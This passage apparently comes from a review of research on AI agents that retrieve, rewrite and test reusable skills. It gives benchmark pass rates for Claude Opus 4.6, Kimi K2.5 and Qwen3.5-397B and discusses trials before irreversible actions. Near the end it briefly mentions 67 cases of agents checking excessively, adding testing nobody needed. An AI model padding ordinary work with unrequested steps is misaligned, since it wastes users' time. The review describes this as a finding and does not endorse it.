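An agent can also adapt a skill before using it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* tested two ways of doing this with skills retrieved from a collection of about 34,000. In task-specific rewriting, the agent tries the task with the retrieved skills and judges its own result without access to the test. It writes new skills that keep what worked, correct what didn't and combine useful parts of several skills. A new run then uses these skills. In general rewriting, a model improves each skill without seeing the task, using practice questions it invents.

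The first group in the table is SkillsBench with its curated skills added to the collection, and the second is SkillsBench without them. The third is Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that nobody designed with skills in mind. Pass rates are in %:

| | No skills | Retrieved skills | General rewriting | Task-specific rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SkillsBench, curated skills in the collection** | | | | |
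| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 48.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.8 | 33.5 | – | 26.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20.5 | 26.7 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| **SkillsBench, no curated skills** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 37.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.8 | 19.8 | – | 23.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20.5 | 19.7 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.0** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 63.3 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.6 | 50.6 | – | 56.2 |
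| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7 | 44.2 | 44.9 | 49.1 |

Task-specific rewriting beat the retrieved skills in seven of nine cases. It added 4.1 to 5.6 points for all three models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When the SkillsBench collection had no curated skills, the changes ranged from −0.5 to +3.3 points. A language model judged that the retrieved skills covered the tasks less well in that setting, which fits the paper's conclusion that rewriting amplifies useful material but can't create it.

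Better content may not explain all of the gains. Claude opened at least one skill in 44.4% of SkillsBench runs before rewriting and in 72.2% afterwards, so part of its improvement may come from the rewritten skills looking more worth opening. The method also gives the agent an extra attempt at the task and adds what it learns to the skill. The fairest comparison would be an agent that just tries the task twice and takes notes, but the experiment doesn't include one.

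That extra attempt is also the main drawback, because the agent has to make a full exploratory run on every task. General rewriting avoids this because one improved skill can serve many tasks, but its effects were small and inconsistent, ranging from −1.0 to +4.9 points.

Rewriting a skill should help when the agent can see the mismatch by comparing the skill with the request, such as a different colour or folder. It is less likely to help when the agent misjudges the problem. In the openpyxl case, the agent's check used the wrong version of the library, and a rewrite based on that check could have recorded the wrong fix as a lesson. The paper suggests that misjudgement also explains why Kimi K2.5's score on SkillsBench fell from 33.5% to 26.7% after rewriting, although it opened skills in 95.2% of those runs.

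### Testing before committing

Of these remedies, only a trial can show that a name's meaning has changed, because neither the skill nor the request contains that information. The small trials in Hu and Huang's simulation were unusually informative, though, because testing on two orders always gave the same result as testing on the full report. A small trial on a real data file could easily miss a rare kind of record.

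A trial catches an error only if the agent checks the result against what the task asked for. In the spreadsheet case, recalculating the formula would have confirmed 0.025, but to catch the error the agent would have had to compare that value with the word "percentage". In the folder case, running the code would have shown that it worked, but the agent would still have had to look in the folder that the instructions named. SCAFFOLD's postconditions have the same limitation when they describe what the skill normally achieves. For example, "The basket holds one more item" is true even if the agent wrongly adds a wine-coloured product.

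Dong and colleagues propose that software should extract the required paths, formats, units and settings from the request before a skill loads, and warn the agent when the skill's defaults conflict with them. They haven't built this check. It would take far fewer resources than a full attempt and could catch the wrong colour and folder, because the request states those requirements, but it would miss anything the user left unsaid.

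The 67 pairs with excessive checking are also a reason not to add "test everything" to every skill. Dong and colleagues suggest matching the amount of testing to the size and risk of the change. An agent can't place a trial order, so on a shopping site the last safe point to check is the page before payment, where it can compare the colour, price and delivery address with the user's request.
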